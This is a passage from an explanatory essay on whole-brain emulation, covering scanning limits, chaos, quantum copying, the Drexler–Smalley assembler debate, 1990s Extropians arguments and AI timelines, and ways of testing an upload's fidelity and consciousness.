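Electron microscope images miss ion channels, and they also give few clues about which receptors a synapse has or which slower chemical signals a neuron responds to. Two neurons with the same shape and connections could therefore behave differently, and Ruth's scan would not show which was which.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best evidence that a scan must capture more than wiring. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring since 1986, yet nobody has made a faithful emulation of the worm. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head, one after another, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes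 more than 300 small proteins that can act as such signals.

This is a strong argument against emulating a brain from its wiring alone, but a scan could record more than wiring. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells until synapses are large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. Fluorescent labels can then mark particular proteins. One group expanded mouse tissue about sixteen times and traced its neurons about as accurately as others do with electron microscopes, while also labelling proteins at the synapses. They then trained software that accurately predicted where some of those proteins were from the shapes alone. If that works for the proteins that matter most, a scan would not have to label everything.

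Nobody yet knows which proteins those are, and recording Ruth's brain while she is alive is unlikely to help much. Instruments inside her skull would face the same physical limits as those inside a mouse's, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. They propose that researchers instead record nearly all of a small animal's neurons in action, map the same animal's brain, and work out rules for predicting the activity from the structure. Researchers could then apply those rules to larger brains. One group has already recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected a map of the same fish's brain in about a year. They regard the mouse as the critical test, because rules learned from a fish may not hold for people.

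Ruth would probably care most about her memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of whom specialise in memory. 70.5% of them agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories primarily through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of its synapses, but they did not agree on which physical features or what scale of detail are critical. Their median estimate of the probability that someone could extract memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure was about 40%. They gave about the same median estimate that a preserved brain could in theory yield a successful emulation.

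The two results are compatible, because someone can believe that memories consist of synaptic strengths and still doubt that those strengths can be measured after death. There is some reason for optimism, since synapses tend to grow as they strengthen and a scan can measure their size. A survey of opinion can't settle whether uploading from a preserved brain would work, but a median of 40% suggests that most of the field considers it possible but far from assured.

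Some of what a scan misses may not matter much. If it didn't record the hormones in Ruth's blood that afternoon, the upload might wake in a different mood, but people change moods every day without becoming someone else. Losing the changes that forty years of practice had made to her synapses would be far worse.

### Chaos

Bryan Moss's first objection to Bostrom was that a computer might not reproduce the brain's chaotic activity. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An initial error *δ*₀ becomes roughly

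*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀e^(*λt*)

where *λ* measures how quickly nearby states separate. The brain very probably contains such activity, because even a network of three neurons can be chaotic.

A more precise scan would keep an emulation matching the original person only slightly longer. Suppose errors in an emulation of Ruth double every tenth of a second. A scan a thousand times more precise would keep the emulation matching her for one more second, and a scan a million times more precise would add two. No feasible scan would let us predict which word she will say an hour from now.

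But Ruth's own brain could not pass that test either. Synapses release their chemicals partly at random. If she could live this morning again from exactly the same state, this randomness would soon send her thoughts in a different direction, and she would be no less herself. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore proposed a softer standard, on which an emulation succeeds if its errors are smaller than the brain's natural noise. It would then do things that Ruth might well have done, even if she didn't do them. A computer can meet this standard because it can run chaotic equations, even though it can't follow the same path through them as another system for very long.

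The reply works for random errors, but systematic ones are more dangerous because they all push in the same direction. If the scanning software underestimated the strength of every inhibitory synapse by 5%, no single neuron might look wrong, but the whole network could become too excitable and have a seizure. A smaller bias might produce a healthy person who was slightly more impulsive than Ruth. This would be harder to detect because chaos will make the upload's behaviour differ from hers even without a bias, so testers would have to compare what each of them *typically* does.

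### Copying a quantum state

Quantum physics sets a stricter limit. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether it might prevent anyone from making a perfect copy of a brain. The relevant result is the no-cloning theorem, and its proof is short. Suppose a machine could copy any quantum state onto a blank one. It would turn |ψ⟩|blank⟩ into |ψ⟩|ψ⟩, and |φ⟩|blank⟩ into |φ⟩|φ⟩. Physical processes of this kind preserve the overlap between two states, a number that measures how alike they are. Before copying, the overlap is ⟨φ|ψ⟩, and afterwards it is ⟨φ|ψ⟩², so

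⟨φ|ψ⟩ = ⟨φ|ψ⟩²

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation, so the machine can copy two states only if they are identical or completely distinct. This means that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown state.

The theorem doesn't prevent copying a computer file, because the zeros and ones in a memory chip are distinct enough for a machine to read without disturbing them. The same should be true of the size of a synapse or the route of an axon, which involve enormous numbers of atoms. The theorem becomes an obstacle at level 11, where Sandberg and Bostrom had already noted that quantum limits on scanning might be a bigger problem than computing power.

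The theorem would rule out uploading only if minds depended on that level. Aaronson treated this as an open question and speculated that microscopic quantum events might sometimes tip a neuron into firing, in which case nobody could copy everything that influences a person's choices. Such events could well occur, but if they act only as random noise, an emulation can generate its own random numbers. A perfect copy would be necessary only if the exact quantum state carried something particular to Ruth, such as a memory or a trait. The state would have to carry it in warm, wet tissue that moves with every heartbeat and breath, and nobody has found a memory or trait stored that way.

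## Whether assemblers can be built, and what might arrive before uploading

A laboratory could slice and map Ruth's brain without molecular machinery, but Bostrom's argument depends on assemblers to build her fast computer and to multiply until there is hardware on a planetary scale. The best-known dispute about whether such machines can be built was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. Smalley read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had started his journey in nanotechnology. But in his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that we would "never" see Drexler's nanometre-scale robots.

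### Fingers, enzymes and water

In passages that Hal Finney copied to the Extropians list that August, Smalley argued that the electrons that bond an atom in place respond to every other atom nearby, so a machine that inserts one atom has to control the neighbouring atoms too. He supposed that it would need a separate arm for each. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit into the space where they had to work, which is about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would cling to the arm that carried it, so the arm often could not release it in the right place.

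Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented it that December with three further letters. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed moving single atoms with fingers, because his tools would hold whole molecules. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, so fingers aren't needed to hold them, and their stickiness helps. He pointed out that enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) and ribosomes (the cell's machines for building proteins) have no such fingers.

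An illustration alongside the letters showed how a tool might release an atom. The tool holds a highly reactive carbon atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the atom attaches. A quarter turn then breaks half of the carbon's bond to the tool, and a pull breaks the other half. The carbon stays behind because it is now bound more firmly to the workpiece than to the tool.

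Smalley answered that larger building blocks have more atoms to control and would need even more fingers. He agreed that Drexler's machine could do precise chemistry if it used something like enzymes instead, but then it would need water. He argued that chemistry in water can't produce silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials in modern technology, so the machine could never build a laser or a fast computer memory. If it worked without water, it would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". The Foresight Institute announced that Smalley now accepted enzyme-like tools, but in his last letter he explained that he had raised enzymes to get Drexler to see their limits.

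In his second letter, Drexler described a factory without enzymes, where conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together. Groups of atoms fixed around the reaction site take the place of a solvent, and most side reactions don't happen because the wrong molecules never meet. He expected the steps to be as reliable as the switching operations in a computer.

Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the right reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. A reaction has to follow a path through a space of many dimensions, and an arm controls only a few of them. Two molecules of ten atoms each have 60 coordinates between them, but an arm that moves and turns one molecule controls only six. Smalley suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

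Nobody has to steer the other 54 coordinates if the right product is much easier to reach than any wrong one. When two reactions compete from the same starting point, the proportion that go wrong is roughly

error rate ≈ e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

where Δ*E* is the extra energy the wrong reaction needs, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, a difference of 0.65 electronvolts, less than a fifth of the energy that holds two carbon atoms together, gives about one error in 100 billion steps. That would be good enough to build the tiny processors in Freitas's book. A solid diamond cube 400 nanometres on a side contains about 11 billion atoms, so at one atom per step, nine cubes in ten would come out perfect.

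The fat-fingers argument does not prove that assemblers are impossible, because it applies to a design Drexler had not proposed, and ribosomes build proteins without meeting Smalley's condition. Smalley's doubt about the list of usable reactions is a much stronger objection, because only experiments can show how long the list is, and Drexler answered with calculations. If Smalley was right about water, the upload argument would be weakened most where it depends on Drexler's diamond computers, which machines that work in water could not build. Such machines might still do a lot inside a living brain.

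### The verdict of 2006 and what came after

The US Congress had asked for an expert judgement on a narrower question, whether molecular self-assembly could manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, parts drift about at random and stick where they fit. A bacterial ribosome, with about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, will put itself together this way in a test tube. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that the method works for materials and simple devices but not for very complex products, because it has no way to correct mistakes. If a product has *n* parts and each has a probability *p* of going in wrongly, the chance of a perfect product is

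(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

With an error rate of one in a million, a product with a million parts comes out perfect 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts does so about once in 22,000 attempts.

The committee also considered Drexler's proposals. It found them hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. It said nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, but it did not call assemblers impossible. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. The first comparison is more favorable to Drexler, because space rockets were later built and nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, and the Foresight Institute's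 *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* treated that recommendation as the main news.

The best evidence for precise construction at the time came from scanning probes, instruments that move an extremely sharp tip across a surface. In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues had used one to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, so at least one reaction already belonged on Smalley's list when he wrote about it. An Australian group had placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon. They covered the silicon with a layer of hydrogen one atom thick, used the tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms, and let phosphorus enter through the gaps. But the probe had only removed the hydrogen. As the National Research Council observed, ordinary chemical processes had produced the flat surface, the hydrogen layer and the tip itself.

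The committee also calculated that if the chip industry kept halving its smallest features every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. At that rate, starting from 90 nanometres, wires should be about 6 nanometres wide by now. Wires on leading chips are closer to 10 nanometres wide, so the industry is a little behind.

Researchers have since made each kind of machine more capable. In 2012, Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney used the hydrogen method to make a transistor whose working part is a single phosphorus atom. A team in Manchester reported in 2013 that a ring-shaped molecule could travel along a track, pick up amino acids and join them in order, though each one took hours. In 2018, engineers in Munich built a DNA arm that swings in an electric field within milliseconds and can carry molecules over tens of nanometres. David Baker shared the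 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction.

An assembler would have to combine abilities that are still spread across these machines. A scanning probe can change strong bonds at a chosen place, but it is a large, slow instrument that cannot make another probe. Billions of DNA arms can assemble themselves in a test tube, but they are soft and mostly move cargo. Designed enzymes make or break strong bonds without guidance, but they generally work in water and perform one kind of reaction. The ribosome is the closest thing in nature to an assembler. It follows instructions and, with the rest of the cell, helps make more ribosomes, but it builds only chains of amino acids.

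Smalley imagined an assembler that placed up to a billion atoms a second. At that rate, a single assembler would need 1.6 million years to build a gram of diamond. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and extend human life. With three years of the decade left, nobody has an assembler that could make a gram of diamond.

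### "A boiling puddle of goo"

In September 1998, a week after Bostrom posted his argument, Peter McCluskey replied to a very different argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written that uploading requires nanotechnology so advanced that someone would have reduced the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo" long before. If Yudkowsky was right, Bostrom's argument would fail even if all the machines worked, because nobody would be alive to upload.

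Yudkowsky used the claim to argue for building superhuman AI as soon as possible. Earlier that month, he had described the world as unstable and able to settle only into a singularity or destruction by nuclear war or "nanowar". By March 1999 he had given dates, which a subscriber called den Otter quoted in a reply. He predicted that a war with nanotechnology would probably come before 2015, and that an AI would improve itself to superhuman level in 2020. The first human would become superhuman in 2025 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2040. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving.

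In August, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, set out what he expected to follow the arrival of nanotechnology if no superhuman mind appeared:

| Time after nanotechnology arrives | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Military "attack goo" |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Shields against accidental grey goo |
| 2 years | A working lunar colony |
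| 4 years | Uploading |
| 6 years | Uploading kiosks at the supermarket |

He added that there would never be a shield against the military kind.

The argument's first premise is that uploading needs advanced nanotechnology. McCluskey replied that Merkle's slicing method needed hardly any new technology and that the main thing missing was money. When Yudkowsky looked at Merkle's report again in 1999, he agreed that the method didn't involve nanotechnology but said it wasn't uploading either. In his view, it would produce a wiring diagram, which might give AI researchers a useful hint but would not preserve a mind.

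He was right that wiring is not enough, as the roundworm shows, but getting the missing information does not obviously require assemblers. Expansion microscopy can label proteins using gels, dyes and ordinary light. The hardest part is learning how neurons respond and change, which takes experiments on them with or without assemblers. So the first premise looks false, although uploading might take much longer without nanotechnology.

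Den Otter found an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's dates. Yudkowsky expected assemblers by about 2015 and nearly everything Drexler had described within a year of that, yet he put uploading in 2040. He explained that the 2040 date assumed no nanotechnology. With nanotechnology, uploading would come four years after assemblers, in 2019, which was a year before his own date for superhuman AI. Uploading would then no longer come too late to compete with AI, so his case depended on the weapons he expected after three months.

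The second premise is that nanotechnology will destroy the world, by accident or on purpose, before anyone uploads, and that nobody can prevent it. The accident is grey goo, in which nanorobots that can survive and copy themselves in the wild turn the living world into more nanorobots. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers to call this "global ecophagy". Den Otter argued that such nanorobots would take more than basic nanotechnology, and that by the time anyone could make them, people would probably be moving into space, and those still on Earth would have ways to fight them.

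Drexler later came to a similar conclusion about accidents. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) describes a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix on manufacturing without free-living replicators. They proposed a factory about as mobile as a desktop printer. It could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but it could not move around or gather its own raw materials. Such a factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler still considered grey goo physically possible, but now thought it an "obsolete distraction" from what people might do deliberately.

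His new design therefore does little to answer Yudkowsky, who had said in 1999 that deliberate weapons worried him more than goo. Yudkowsky thought that people always use technology with military potential, and that the restraints on nuclear weapons would not apply to nanotechnology. He argued that one person in a laboratory could produce a full arsenal within hours, so there would be too many players for a balance of power, and each would have a reason to strike first. Another subscriber had suggested open-source development to keep governments and companies from working on nanotechnology in secret. That might reduce secrecy, but it would also increase the number of players.

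Den Otter replied that the world had lived with nuclear weapons for more than fifty years without a nuclear war, and that most people would probably survive even a full-scale one. History partly supports each of them. The United States did use its first atomic bombs, as Yudkowsky's rule would predict, but no country has used one in war since 1945. Yudkowsky's argument also requires someone to use a weapon on a scale that leaves nobody to upload, and to do so within about four years. If *h* is the chance of such a catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for four years is (1 − *h*)⁴. That is 6% if *h* is 50%, 66% if *h* is 10% and 92% if *h* is 2%. To say that someone would "long since" have destroyed the Earth, Yudkowsky would need *h* to be close to 50%.

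His own account of what would happen doesn't support such a high figure. He expected the US government to confiscate the technology and then keep it secret, conquer the world, or provoke another country into a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He wrote that the result would be a dictatorship or a nanowar. A dictatorship would be terrible, but its scientists could still develop uploading.

Yudkowsky used this argument to decide whether to wait for uploading before building AI. In September 1998, den Otter had proposed comparing the risk of a disaster during the extra years needed to upload people with the risk that AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky put the chance that superhuman minds would be benevolent at 50%. If waiting ten years for uploads entirely removed the 50% risk that they would not be, waiting would be safer as long as the chance of some other fatal disaster was below about 6.7% a year.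 Yudkowsky doubted that waiting would remove the risk at all, because he trusted humans even less than AIs. He also expected the first enhanced humans to build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind would be easier than untangling an evolved one.

### Why AI will probably come first

Assemblers did not arrive by 2015, so Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology remains untested. His expectation that AI would come before uploading looks much better, though for reasons unrelated to grey goo.

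In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their predicted dates sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Until recently, the most bullish of them gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

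Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. It would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the estimate is a weak basis for predicting a particular year. But emulation is so far behind that the forecast could be wrong by a decade and AI would still come first. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and even the best simulations of a roundworm cannot learn.

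Hanson considered the opposite order in 1994, but he was comparing copying a brain with writing an intelligent program by hand, which was very hard. AI companies succeeded by training large networks on text and other data. Like copying a brain, training produces a capable program without anyone having to design it in detail, but it does not require a brain scan.

Superhuman AI could also make uploading possible, perhaps soon after the AI itself arrives. This is the best argument against assuming that uploading must be decades away. AI could check the brain maps, design better microscopes and work out which measurements to make. Yudkowsky told den Otter in 1999 that a faithful upload would require help from a superhuman mind, and if so, AI would have to come first. Bryan Moss preferred that order because he thought the public would accept uploading only if AI came first and people didn't see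 AI as a destroyer of jobs.

Physical work would still take time. One of the best methods of expansion microscopy images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of brain in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that speed, a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take one microscope about 900,000 years. Other microscopes already collect images 56 times faster, though not yet in enough detail. If engineers solved that problem, 16,000 of these faster microscopes could scan Ruth's brain in a year. At roughly $200,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion. A government in a hurry could afford that, but somebody would have to manufacture the microscopes, and the brain would have to be scanned again for each additional round of protein labels.

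The AI would also have to learn how neurons change over hours and days. One way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them to see what changed. New neurons take one to three months to mature, and preserving a neuron kills it, so each neuron gives only one measurement. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. The AI might replace some of them with detailed molecular simulations, but it would still have to check the simulations against real cells.

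A sensible project would then test everything on mice before taking apart a person's brain. Mistakes at that stage would mean returning to experiments in dishes. Even with excellent planning and unlimited software, the work could hardly take less than six months, and a year or several years seems more likely. That is far sooner than people could do it alone, but AI development would continue in the meantime.

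AI might shorten the work further by inventing assemblers. Drexler told Smalley that molecular manufacturing would need a coordinated engineering effort over several stages, with each generation of tools building the next. AI could coordinate that effort, supply designs, and search for reactions to add to Smalley's list. Better protein design might provide the early tools. However, the first experiments would use existing instruments at ordinary speeds, so AI would face the same limits as fast uploads. Nobody can say whether this would take months or decades, because the obstacles that the National Research Council identified were mostly missing experiments. If AI did succeed, it would replace uploads as the cause of the transition in Bostrom's argument, and people might first be uploaded after that transition.

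### Whether to hurry emulation research

Some people want uploads sooner because they worry about AI. An accurate upload of Ruth would begin with her values, whereas developers have to instil values in an AI and may fail. Many copies of trustworthy people could supervise AI systems, or carefully improve themselves until they could compete with those systems.

Cost is one difficulty with this plan. Holding an upload of Ruth in fast memory might take 20,000 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, running her at normal speed would cost $40,000 an hour. If a large AI model needs 16 such chips, the same hardware could run 1,250 copies of it. Newer chips have more memory, and an upload that used less memory might need far fewer chips, but AI systems would become cheaper too. Hanson's economy of copies requires uploads to cost less than the alternatives. With capable AI available,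 only work that specifically needed a human mind would justify the expense.

A more serious objection is that emulation research might bring dangerous AI closer. To emulate a whole brain, researchers have to understand many parts of it, including how its neurons learn, and they will not understand them all at once. For years they would have partial emulations that could not reproduce a person but might contain some of what makes brains intelligent. AI companies are good at using such discoveries and would not need a complete emulation to do so. If the research stopped halfway, it would have made AI more powerful without producing any trustworthy uploads.

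Researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge by training the emulation until it performs well, as Lappalainen's group did with the fly's visual system. That is reasonable for studying how a fly sees motion. In an upload, it could produce a mind that solves problems well but learns in ways no human does, and so lacks at least some of the human character that was supposed to make it safe.

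This objection is strongest against research on the brain's learning rules. A project that only maps connections gives AI developers much less to borrow, so some people who worry about AI support mapping but oppose the rest of the research. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, which suggests that partial emulations might not help much either. Defenders of the objection can answer that neuroscience has had little to offer because neuroscientists still understand so little about the brain, and that a project close to success would have more to offer.

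The objection also depends on timing. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, emulation research will have done little harm or good, because AI developers will have had hardly any partial emulations to borrow from and uploads will not exist when people need them. Both the danger and the benefit are much larger if AI progress stalls, or if governments halt it for long enough for emulation to catch up.

A halt is probably the best case for spending money on emulation now, and it is possible to estimate how much a head start would be worth. Suppose that governments have stopped AI development, that the agreement has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and that uploads will take *T* months to build. The chance that the agreement lasts long enough is e^(−*hT*). Finishing Δ months sooner, where Δ is small, raises that chance by about

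*h*Δe^(−*hT*)

This gain is greatest, at Δ/(e*T*), when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning the agreement lasts, on average, as long as the uploads take. If uploads take twelve months and earlier research saves one of them, the chance of having uploads in time rises by about three percentage points. It rises by less if the agreement is very stable, because the uploads would arrive in time anyway, or if it is very fragile, because they would be too late even with the extra month. Earlier research might save less than a month, since an advanced AI could redo most of it quickly.

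## How to tell whether a copy or replacement is faithful and conscious

Suppose a team scans Ruth's brain and creates an upload that greets her daughter by name and asks for a violin. The family would want to know whether the upload thinks and behaves as Ruth would, and whether it feels anything. Answering one question might not answer the other, since a badly damaged upload might suffer vividly while remembering almost nothing of Ruth's life, and a perfect imitation might feel nothing. Experiments could reveal a lot about the upload's fidelity, but it is much less clear that any experiment could reveal whether it has experiences.

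### Checking one neuron at a time

Gradual replacement lets doctors test each part before relying on it. In nanotransfer, the method Chalmers describes, each device spends a while receiving the same signals as the neuron it will replace, so doctors can compare what the device would have done with what the neuron does.

The match has to be very close because the brain has 86 billion neurons. If 0.1% of the replacements fail, Ruth has 86 million faulty neurons, more than a mouse has in its brain. She would need a failure rate of about one in 124 billion to have even odds of no faulty neurons.

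She probably doesn't need anything that good, since people lose neurons as they age and stay recognisably themselves. The harm depends on which neurons fail and how. If the 86 million failures were scattered at random, they might make little difference. But a device that can't replace some unusual type of neuron will fail for every neuron of that type. About 70,000 neurons deep in the brain release orexin, a chemical that helps keep people awake, and people who lose most of them develop narcolepsy. All 70,000 could fail in a brain that was 99.9% correct. A replacement that fires too often could also do more damage than a dead one, because it sends false signals to thousands of other cells.

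Rare faults are hard to catch in the time available. A neuron that fires four times a second produces about 346,000 spikes in a day. If a device goes wrong on average once in every million spikes, there is about a 71% chance that no fault will appear during a full day of comparison.

Small errors that pass every check can also add up. Suppose that surgeons replace Ruth's brain in a thousand sessions, and that each session leaves her with 99.9% of the patience she had the day before. Nobody would notice such a small loss. But after the last session, the fraction of her original patience that remains is

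0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To keep 99% of it, each session would have to preserve 99.999%.

This calculation assumes that every session pushes in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower her patience by 0.1%, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the typical drift after a thousand sessions would be about 3%. The doctors should therefore worry most about a consistent bias, which they can detect by comparing Ruth with a record from before the first session. If their tests can detect a 5% change, this comparison would reveal the drift after 52 sessions, when most of her brain was still intact, whereas comparing each day with the one before would never reveal it. Her family would be poor judges of this kind of change because they would get used to it day by day.

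### Predicting activity and disturbing it

A destructive scan leaves no living neurons to compare with the emulation, so testers have to judge the emulation as a whole. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed way to do this. They want something similar to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which AI researchers used to compete. ImageNet gave everyone the same measure of progress without settling what intelligence is.

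One of the most advanced benchmarks they describe is ZAPBench, which uses recordings from a young zebrafish. A model receives ten seconds of the fish's brain activity and must predict the next thirty. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity across more than 70,000 neurons.

A good score is weaker evidence than it may seem. The recording has only about one measurement a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. If a neuron is quiet 99% of the time, a model that always predicts silence will be right 99% of the time. A model can also forecast the activity from statistical patterns without reproducing any of its causes, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation. To know what counts as a good score, testers also have to repeat the experiment on the same fish and measure how much its activity differs between trials.

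Recording alone may not be enough, even in principle. Suppose two of Ruth's neurons always fire together. One might drive the other, or a third neuron might drive both, and emulations built on either assumption would match the recording equally well. To tell which is right, a researcher would have to make one neuron fire on its own and see whether the other follows. In animals, researchers can do this with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so a flash can switch them on or off. If an emulation correctly predicts the effects of disturbances that its builders never saw, it probably reproduces how the neurons affect one another.

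This is the best test of an emulation's inner workings, but it requires disturbing a living brain. Before a destructive scan, Ruth's doctors would have to record how her neurons respond to a sample of disturbances, then hide the results from the people building the emulation. Even a large sample would cover only a tiny part of her brain.

Another approach is to test reconstruction methods on an invented brain. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, describes a planned "Brain Emulation Challenge". The foundation designs an artificial brain, produces the data a scan of it would yield, and asks researchers to reconstruct the brain from the data. Since the designers know the right answer, they can show researchers exactly where a method went wrong. However, an artificial brain contains only what its designers thought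 of. If they left out the molecules that drift between a roundworm's neurons, a method that can't detect such molecules could still pass. The foundation reported in December 2025 that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

### Behaviour, memories and friends

Zanichelli and colleagues also describe an "embodied Turing test", which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and others proposed in 2023. A virtual animal passes if it copes with new surroundings, threats and tasks so well that observers can't distinguish it from a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. The test checks only behaviour, not what happens inside the model, so it cannot show that something is an emulation. It is also limited to what all beavers do, whereas Ruth's family would care about what is peculiar to her.

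The 2025 report has a stricter scale for an emulation's outputs. The lowest level covers simple responses, a few basic traits and learning that lasts for seconds, while the highest covers a complete personality, sensible behaviour in situations unlike any used to build the model, and learning that continues for years. The report also rates existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

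Testers would have to be careful about judging an emulation of Ruth by its violin playing. Practice tunes a player's brain and spinal cord to the length and weight of her arms, so a perfect emulation might play badly with a robot's arms. Bad playing would be evidence of a bad scan only if it failed to improve with practice.

Memories are easier to test fairly. Before the scan, Ruth could write twenty multiple-choice questions about her life that only she can answer, with four options each, and seal the answers in an envelope. The odds of guessing all twenty are about one in a trillion. She should also take the test herself a month later, because she will have forgotten some answers or changed her mind. If she matches only eighteen of the sealed answers, an upload that matches eighteen has done as well as she did.

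Nobody can yet read even one such memory from a preserved brain. The Carboncopies Foundation helps run a competition that offers a $100,000 grand prize for decoding a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. In November 2025 the organisers gave $25,000 to each of four papers for progress towards that goal. The grand prize was still unclaimed, and people at the event disagreed about what should count as non-trivial.

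Friends would notice things that no questionnaire covers, such as Ruth's timing when she tells a joke. But they would also be grieving and hopeful, and a language model trained on her letters might fool them for a while. A fairer test, possible only if Ruth survives the scan, would have them chat by text with either her or the upload, without knowing which. If they guessed correctly 60% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance, about 200 conversations would give a good chance of detecting the difference.

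### Animals, gamers and "suicide volunteers"

In the summer of 1999, den Otter and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about who should be uploaded first. Den Otter wanted to start with animals of increasing complexity and move on to human volunteers. He hoped to recruit people who didn't "grasp the full potential of being uploaded", and later suggested that serious gamers would queue up to enter the "ultimate game". He thought the procedure need not be very risky if it was reversible, with the brain kept intact and consciousness able to switch between the brain and the machine. Once uploaded, a person could test improvements on slow-running copies of himself, then delete the copies or merge with them.

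Yudkowsky replied that the first uploads would be more like "suicide volunteers". A rough, destructive scan would probably arrive before a perfect, harmless one, and the volunteers would have no "transhuman observer", the superhuman helper he thought a faithful upload required. He added that the tests would cover only scanning, and that later upgrades would be more dangerous because human minds had not evolved to tolerate changes to their architecture.

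Den Otter answered that if people could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, they could probably upload a human. Yudkowsky called this a "Big 'if'". He estimated that reversible uploading would arrive in about 2060, twenty years after the destructive kind. He also asked whether den Otter's copies would mind being killed. The following March, Yudkowsky suggested that the most rational course might be to build a superhuman AI first and let it do the upgrading.

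Den Otter was right that animal tests would reduce the risk, but three animals are far too few. Even if the procedure failed 63% of the time, three tests would all succeed about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, researchers would need about 300 successes without a failure. Animal tests also can't reveal every kind of damage. They could show that an uploaded monkey remembers a maze, but not whether the procedure damages a sense of humour.

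Yudkowsky didn't explain in these messages what the superhuman observer would do. Presumably it would work out which of the countless small differences between a brain and its emulation matter. That would be very useful, but the observer would still need measurements from real brains, including animal ones. Its help might make den Otter's plan a good one, apart from the choice of volunteers, because people who don't understand what they are volunteering for cannot properly consent.

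A reversible procedure would also reveal less than den Otter hoped. If Ruth's brain lies dormant while the upload runs, she will wake with no memory of being an upload unless technicians write the upload's memories into her brain. A perfect functional duplicate would record the same memories whether or not it felt anything, so Ruth would sincerely report that being an upload felt normal in either case.

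### Why the upload's word is not enough

The same problem affects anything an upload says about its experiences. The effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that an upload is conscious depends on how likely the evidence would be in each case:

new odds = old odds × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not conscious)

A perfect functional duplicate of Ruth says what Ruth would say, so it says "I'm conscious" whether or not it is. Because that answer is equally probable in both cases, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and hearing the answer doesn't change the odds that the duplicate is conscious. Closer questioning doesn't help, because the duplicate gives Ruth's answers to those questions too. As Chalmers observes, nobody has a "consciousness meter".

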